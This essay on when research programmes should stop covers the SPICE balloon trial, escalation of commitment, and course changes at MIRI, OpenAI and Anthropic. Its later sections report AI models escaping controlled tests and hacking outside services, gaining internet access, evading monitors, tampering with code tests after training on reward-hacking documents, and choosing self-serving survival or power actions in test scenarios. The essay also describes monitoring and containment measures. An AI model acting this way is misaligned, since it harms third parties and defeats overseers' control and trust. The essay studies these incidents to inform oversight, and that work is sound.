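The SPICE project (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) investigated how well particles high in the atmosphere would reflect heat and light back into space, as the particles from a large volcanic eruption do. Three public research councils paid for it, including EPSRC, which funds engineering and physical science. Much of the work used laboratories and computer models, but the engineers also planned to test part of a delivery system outdoors by flying a balloon 1 km up on the end of a hose and spraying water from it.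 A working system would have needed a balloon about 20 km up.

Slides about the project from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describe the test both as a balloon spraying water over the English countryside and as the UK's first field trial of climate-engineering technology. Both descriptions were accurate, but someone who had only the first in mind would ask whether the balloon might fall on anybody. The second also raises the question of what the test was preparing for.

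EPSRC placed a gate before the balloon flight. The panel consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and a member from civil society, and it met in June 2011. It considered whether the team had

1. identified the risks and made them acceptable;
2. complied with the relevant regulations;
3. explained clearly what the test was and what it was for;
4. described possible uses and effects of the technology, and arranged to review them;
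5. found ways to understand what the public and interested groups thought.

The panel was satisfied on safety and regulation but wanted the team to do more work on communication, future uses and public views. In September, EPSRC postponed the planned flight so that the team could do this work. By then, news of the flight had spread and campaign groups had demanded its cancellation.

Researchers had meanwhile been asking members of the public about the trial. According to *Deliberating stratospheric aerosols for climate geoengineering and the SPICE project* (2013), almost all participants were willing to let it go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using the particles. Participants evidently regarded the trial and the technology as separate questions, so if the panel had asked only about the trial, it would have found broad support and missed the worry about the technology.

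In May 2012 Matthew Watson, who led the project, announced that the team had cancelled the balloon flight. He cited the lack of agreed rules for geoengineering experiments, and a patent application for related technology that people connected with the work had filed before the project began. The laboratory and modelling work continued.

The gate worked in one respect, because the panel identified the unanswered questions before the launch. It handled the patent less well, since none of the five criteria covered who might profit. It is harder to say whether the cancellation was right. The water would have harmed nobody, and the flight might have shown that a long hose is too unstable in the wind to be practical, which would have been useful to opponents of geoengineering as well. But each successful test gives more people a stake in the next one, which is a serious reason to stop early, given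 Collingridge's work on entrenched technologies.

For the rent tool, the institute could have placed one gate before predicting arrears for individual households and another before releasing the code. At each gate the panel should ask what the next stage would make possible, whether the present one is safe, and whether any of the developers own shares in a letting-software company.

### Escalation of commitment

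All these methods assume that people will change course when the evidence warrants it. Psychologists call the opposite tendency *escalation of commitment*, where people put more into a failing course of action because they have already committed to it.

The idea comes from *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), which reports an experiment with 240 business students. Each student played an executive at a struggling company that had $10 million to spend on research and development in one of its two divisions. Some students chose the division themselves, while others read that someone else had already chosen it. Half of the students then learned that, five years later, the chosen division had returned to profit while the other had sunk further into loss, and half learned the reverse. Everyone then divided another $20 million between the divisions.

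Staw expected students who had made a bad choice to try to justify it by spending more. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had chosen the original division themselves gave it 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) after bad results and 46.0% (about $9 million) after good ones. The difference was smaller among students who had not made the first choice.

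Students who had made a choice allocated money differently after bad news, but the experiment could not show that they were wrong. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students did not have enough information to work out which investment was better, so a case existed for either. For example, a division that is losing money may be the one that most needs research.

Later attempts to repeat Staw's finding have mostly failed. Singer and Singer tested the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect on 96 people, who reinvested 46%, compared with 64.8% in Staw's study. Armstrong and colleagues made seven comparisons involving 365 people, using decisions about advertising or product design instead of research spending. Participants reinvested an average of 54.1% after bad results and about 55% after good ones. In five of the seven comparisons the difference was in the opposite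 direction to Staw's, and none of the differences was clearly more than chance. These participants had all made the first choice themselves, which should have made the effect strongest, but people may reason differently about advertising.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers used a Polish translation of Staw's original story in a replication published in Economics and Business Review (2021). They analysed data from 365 people. Participants gave more money to the division that was doing well, and whether they had made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference. Białek and colleagues left out a step in which Staw's students had explained their choice in writing, because they thought it would confuse the comparison by improving people's memory of the material. But having to defend a choice in writing may be part of what commits a person to it.

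The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's database of replications lists this failed replication and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plans in advance, found partial support for Staw. The effect may exist under some conditions, but a research director should not assume that her staff will show it just because they started a programme.

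Studies of real organisations find escalation more consistently, but they are harder to interpret. Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, describe research on banks in which senior managers held on to problem loans, and the banks were more willing to give them up after a change of executives. Supervisors who had supported hiring or promoting a clerical worker rated that worker too favourably. American basketball teams gave their early draft picks more playing time than their performance justified. In each case, people may have had other reasons for their decisions. A new bank executive, for instance, has an incentive to write off bad loans quickly, while people still blame her predecessor for them.

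### Agreeing beforehand when to stop

The remedies for escalation take so little effort that they are worth using even if the bias is weaker than Staw thought. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several in an experiment. One of the most effective was to set minimum targets below which the policy would change. The rent institute could write such closing conditions into the programme's first budget, because conditions written later would probably be set at levels the project already met. For example, it might end tool development if fewer than eight of twenty councils are using the tool after a year, or if letting agents make more than a tenth of the lookups.

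Simonson and Staw also found that making failure less threatening to the person in charge helped somewhat. A developer who knows she will have a job in the misuse programme has less reason to defend the tool. But another of their remedies, holding people accountable for how they decide, failed to replicate in a 2021 study. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* reports that the researchers followed the original procedure as closely as they could, then tried again with even stronger accountability.

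Another remedy is to have people who did not start the programme decide whether it continues, much as independent committees monitor clinical trials. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support. They did not find support for making failure less threatening, which had worked in Simonson and Staw's experiment. The case for new reviewers is weaker if Białek and colleagues are right that personal responsibility makes no difference. New reviewers may still help, because they have no friends on the project and will ask questions that the founders no longer ask. They also know less, so the institute should let the founders give evidence but not vote.

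Intervention can discourage people from admitting that a project is failing. McNamara (2002) distinguishes refusing to acknowledge failure from continuing to invest in a failing project. Researchers have studied the refusal much less. If a missed target means that outsiders take over, the project's leader has a reason to report that she narrowly met it. The institute should therefore have someone outside the project count the councils and the lookups.

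Without an end date, the tool team continues until somebody takes on the unpleasant task of proposing to close it. If the programme ends on 31 March unless the institute renews it, the team has to argue for more time, and the reviewers can compare its case with the case for misuse research. This works only if the institute might really refuse, since staff soon stop taking renewal seriously if everyone always gets it. End dates also unsettle people, and a good developer may leave six months early rather than wait for the decision. The institute can lose fewer good people by deciding well before the date and by telling staff early which of them it will keep whatever happens to the tool.

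## How AI research organisations have changed course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit, has changed its main programme five times since 2000, and one of those changes reversed its purpose. It has usually published its reasons, so outsiders can see what persuaded its leaders and whether they were responding to harm or to a lack of progress. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have much more to lose by stopping work, but both stopped part of theirs in 2026.

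### MIRI's early changes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. According to a history that MIRI published in January 2024, Yudkowsky then looked into how to make such a system safe and concluded that this assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to the *alignment problem* of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

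Yudkowsky changed course because of harm he predicted. No smarter-than-human AI existed, so he had no actual harm to measure and changed his mind by working through the argument. MIRI also gave up little by changing course, because it had no such system to abandon.

From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly built communities of people interested in clear reasoning and in threats to humanity's survival. In 2013 it moved to *agent foundations*, mathematical research on basic questions such as how a system can reason about a world it is part of. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to a programme in which engineers wrote software to test ideas for building AI that people could understand and direct from the start.

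### The 2018 policy on disclosure

In 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". The institute would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

Soares worried that research on how to direct a powerful AI might be an information hazard, because it might also help people build one. He illustrated the uncertainty with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper limit for each result, which tells the user how large the error could be but doesn't make computers faster. A discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory by itself can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but the researchers who developed image recognition relied on it. MIRI couldn't tell which of the two its results would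 resemble, and might not know for years.

The hazard would matter less if powerful AI were very close, because other researchers would have little time to build on MIRI's ideas. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if it was very close.

He also thought that secrecy would help the research. Some researchers had been avoiding ideas that might prove dangerous, because they felt they had to work out an idea's implications before mentioning it to anyone. At retreats where discussions were confidential, they reported thinking more freely. The policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers before publication.

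This evidence was thin, because the reports came from MIRI's own staff and Soares did not claim that any of MIRI's publications had sped up AI. He conceded that working AI researchers weren't using its theories at all. However, he faced the same asymmetry that makes a pause valuable, since MIRI could publish a withheld result later but could not withdraw a published one.

Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, reduce criticism from outsiders, and leave it with less to show donors. People elsewhere would lose ideas they could have used, and keeping secrets would take time and strain friendships. He expected MIRI to face most of these problems in full and still make faster progress overall.

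### Giving up on the research

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They changed course because of a lack of progress; no one had reported any harm. Soares and Yudkowsky were two of the three people whose ideas had started the programme, yet they gave it up within four years instead of escalating their commitment to it.

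MIRI's secrecy policy made its judgement hard to check. Outsiders had seen few of the results, so they could not tell whether an approach had failed or MIRI had dropped it too early. Researchers elsewhere also could not learn which ideas to avoid. MIRI had recognised that losing outside criticism would harm its research, but the loss also weakened any later decision about whether to continue.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, while supporting its older research on a small scale and writing up its views. In its January 2024 update, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If they would not, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

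MIRI gave two kinds of evidence for the change. It had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, partly because the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also found people more willing to listen. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking guests how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

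This evidence shows that officials had begun to discuss the danger, but not that they would restrict anything, and MIRI did not claim more than that. It thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed and chose it because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. This is a sound way to compare programmes, but the choice then depends on small differences between small probabilities, which nobody can estimate well.

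One member of staff, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She accepted a short push on policy but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run. She wanted more staff for experimental work, and she wanted technical research that regulators could use, such as safety standards. She also expected persuading decision makers in AI laboratories to achieve more than hoping for major regulation within one to three years. Because MIRI published her objection with the decision, readers can later judge the decision against a specific alternative.

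One reader also objected that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence of how hard the problem was. The reader compared them to nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the problem insoluble, but it is less effective against MIRI's claim that the solution would come too late. No one can schedule a conceptual breakthrough, and the median estimate in an autumn 2023 poll of MIRI researchers was that human-level AI was nine years away.

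Another reader worried about the new strategy's own downside risk. If MIRI told the public that alignment was extremely hard and the field then appeared to make progress, people might stop listening to MIRI's other warnings. A defender of the strategy answered that MIRI did not depend on this argument alone, since it made several. But he admitted that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he thought researchers could solve alignment in time.

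MIRI changed course slowly. In a status report at the end of 2024, about four years after Soares had judged the old programme a failure, it said it had spent much of the year hiring and training people for its new teams. It could take its time because it had about $16 million in reserve, enough for roughly two more years. It did not know how many of the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund policy work. A reader complained that the report contained "barely any details" of what MIRI had done that year. A member of the communications team agreed and said it was reasonable for donors to wait.

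By 2026 the new programme had produced publicly visible results. Soares, now MIRI's president, had written the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, and Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026) describes it as one of the publishing phenomena of 2025. In the interview he proposed that the United States and China monitor advanced AI chips as they would the material for nuclear weapons. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that he wants to halt the training of general-purpose AI but would allow narrower systems, such as those for cancer research. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 50%. Geoffrey Hinton, an eminent AI scientist, puts it at around 10%.

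Book sales and interviews are a poor measure of MIRI's success, just as downloads are a poor measure of the hypothetical rent tool's. MIRI set out to get an international agreement to halt the most dangerous work, and governments had not made one by late 2026.

### Whether safety research sped up AI

MIRI worried that its research might help people build more powerful AI, though few AI developers ever used it. Other safety research has had a far larger commercial effect. The best-known example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people choose the better of two outputs from a system, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

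In 2017, Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and his colleagues showed in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* that an AI system could learn a task from a person's comparisons of its behaviour. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. They hoped the method would help people communicate goals they could not write down. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off a rush of investment in AI.

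In January 2023 Christiano defended research on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF had added little to the commercial value of language models, because training them to imitate good answers written by people worked nearly as well. Where RLHF did make models more useful, he argued, it mostly revealed abilities they already had. Without it, companies would have underestimated their models for longer, then advanced more abruptly once they noticed what the models could do. He also thought that safety researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could study how it failed, for example when people can no longer judge which output is better.

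Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was among the critics who replied. He thought ChatGPT's success had drawn a great deal of money into AI and intensified competition between companies, and that RLHF was responsible for a substantial part of this.

OpenAI's 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives the critics some support. People preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The training evidently made the smaller model seem much more useful. But the researchers had first trained it to imitate answers written by people, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RLHF.

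Much of the disagreement is about how much later another company would have released an equally popular chatbot. Nobody has measured that delay, and Christiano was judging his own work. His claim that imitation was a close substitute is plausible, and it makes a delay of years hard to believe. But a delay of several months remains possible, and critics who expect powerful AI soon would still consider that serious.

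Christiano's argument about abrupt progress implies that even a reliable estimate of the interval would not show whether the research did harm, because people might use the earlier warning to prepare. Both sides would also have to say what they think society did with the time.

### Whether warnings about AI make it misbehave

Language models are trained on text that includes safety papers, news reports and science fiction about AI systems that deceive people. A model trained on many such accounts might learn that this is how an AI behaves. In 2025 the researcher Alex Turner called the possible result *self-fulfilling misalignment*. If he is right, safety researchers add to the risk when they publish descriptions of deceptive AI that models are later trained on.

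*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment on whether descriptions of reward hacking can change a model's behaviour. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. The researchers wrote one set of documents claiming that Anthropic's model Claude often did this and another claiming that it never did, with no worked examples in either. A model trained further on the first set flattered users more and occasionally tampered with the tests for its code. Training similar to that of a commercial product then removed the most serious behaviour. The experiment shows that description alone can have an effect, but the researchers used artificial documents and added them after the model's main training.

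In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first used ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the main training text, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The third and fourth used the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving badly and well, respectively, in difficult situations.

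The team then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival at people's expense. Of these scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the artificial documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the team wrote no documents to match them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

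| Training text | Scenarios matched by the added documents | Scenarios without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row suggests that what people write about AI affects models. It doesn't show how much of the effect comes from safety research, because the filter removed fictional villains and general discussion of AI as well as technical papers. To measure the contribution of safety research, someone would have to remove only that research.

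The third row is weaker evidence than it looks. The extra documents raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51% on the matched scenarios and had no effect on the others. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so both rates may partly reflect a small model's poor grasp of the questions.

All four models then went through the same further training, the kind used to turn a raw model into a helpful assistant. Afterwards, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The model trained on good examples still did better than the one trained on ordinary text. When the researchers instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

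These results suggest that adding good examples works better than asking researchers to withhold information. Adding them only in the last 1% of the main training achieved most of the benefit, and the models' average score on tests of general ability fell by just 2 to 4 points. A few details might still be worth withholding. Tice and colleagues note that a full account of how people monitor a model's reasoning could help the model infer when it is being monitored.

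Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run for each version, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. Their test, choosing between two written answers, is also much simpler than acting over hours with access to a computer. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and their later training left out several methods that leading companies now use. A larger model might be more affected by what it reads, or its later training might remove the effect completely.

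### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text it was given. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online or write spam, so it withheld the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and released one with 124 million. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November.

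Between the stages, OpenAI searched online forums for discussion of misuse, tested software for detecting the model's text and tracked other groups building similar models. It also gave outside researchers early access. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories that the models had written. The full model's stories scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the one released in May. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their ideology. OpenAI's detection software identified text from the full model about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on without other evidence.

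OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was weak reassurance, since a careful propagandist wouldn't discuss plans on an open forum. The credibility scores were a better reason to release the full model, because they suggested that it would be little more dangerous than the version already in circulation. The restriction was also becoming less effective, because more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had built equivalents, and two students at Brown University had published theirs in August.

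Some AI researchers had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. The nine months do not show whether they were right, because there might have been just as little misuse if OpenAI had released everything in February. But the delay did relatively little harm, and at each stage the company could have stopped before releasing the next version.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped work in 2026 because of what its models had done during development, whereas in 2019 it was worried about what people would do with its model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July some of the models broke out of a controlled test and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The table lists the decisions that followed. *Reinforcement learning* here means training in which a model attempts tasks and gets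 rewards for success, and Astra is OpenAI's most capable series of models.

| Decision | Trigger | Scope | Condition for restarting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in research computing, July | The Hugging Face incident | Use of the most capable models in research wherever they could run code or reach the internet | A separate check of each piece of work against new security rules | Some work resumed quickly, but much of the work on Astra was still waiting on 18 August |
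| Pause in training, announced 18 August | The same incident, and early evidence that Astra could be critically dangerous in cybersecurity | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Stronger security and wider monitoring, and for the largest run more evidence of good behaviour from smaller ones | Two weeks for most of the training; the largest run started on 28 August |
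| Pause in training, 20 September | A research model gained limited access to the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | Stronger containment, tested by attempts to break it | Work resumed on 1 October, without live internet access |
| Shelved release, September | Doubts about whether GPT-6.1 Astra would keep within the limits people set for it | A public release planned for October | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards | OpenAI still gave it as an example of a model held back on 18 November |

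The July incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused on the work it thought most dangerous and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI later reviewed its models' past activity more widely and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions.

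OpenAI's new monitoring has an explicit threshold for action. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators, which aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of an important security limit, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing by default is reasonable when a mistaken pause wastes a few hours of computing and a missed breach could harm another company. The drawback is that the monitoring needs a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

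OpenAI responded to the September incident more readily than it had to the evidence before July. The research model had obtained only limited access, and the company said it had contained the problem, but it still paused its most advanced training for 11 days. During the pause, it tested its defences by having teams of AI agents look for ways out. According to the company's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems, some of which let them reach the live internet.

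The pause was therefore more informative than the American pauses on gain-of-function research, because OpenAI could stop the risky training and still experiment on the barriers around it. The result was mixed. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open whether they found routes that were harder to use or that the monitors could detect.

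Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

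OpenAI also began to change how it decides whether to continue training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, the organised arguments, backed by evidence, that aviation and nuclear power use to show a system is safe enough. OpenAI called this standard an aspiration because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

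A safety case is useful only if it could lead somebody to refuse permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to staff use to public release. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Unlike the members of a clinical trial's monitoring committee, most of the people who decide work for the organisation that wants to continue, although the board committee is one step removed from it.

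Some of the conditions are also vague. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI will keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that OpenAI has not explained which safeguards would be enough. OpenAI is also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until it meets the company's standards, which OpenAI has not explained either. A competitor's new release could make OpenAI quicker to decide that the model meets them, so writing down the required test results now would be safer.

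### Anthropic's pauses and its earlier pledge

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured security tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. It also reassigned staff. The training pause lasted several weeks and applied only to those environments.

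Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 required the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause on those grounds if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk.

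Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument if a rival is close behind, because a pause would then gain little time and Anthropic might lose the influence and income it uses for safety research.

Each of the leading companies can also make this argument by truthfully pointing to the others, as the housing institute and its software rival could. A company that will stop only when it is well ahead will rarely stop in a close race, when people are most likely to neglect safety. Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that he worried about danger building up gradually, without any single moment that set off an alarm. A fixed threshold is meant to set off an alarm in such cases.

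The old pledge had a weakness too, because Anthropic could remove it without anyone else's consent. Companies make such promises well before keeping them would require sacrifices, and can revise them as that time approaches. A contract, a law or an agreement between competitors would be harder to change. An agreement between competitors would also address Anthropic's objection, because no company would have to stop alone.

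The August pause shows that Anthropic was still willing to interrupt its work without the pledge. But stopping some training environments for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a new model untrained while competitors finish theirs. OpenAI's longest general halt to its most advanced training in 2026 was similarly short, about two weeks. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a bigger sacrifice, because OpenAI gave up a planned release and could not know how long the delay would last.
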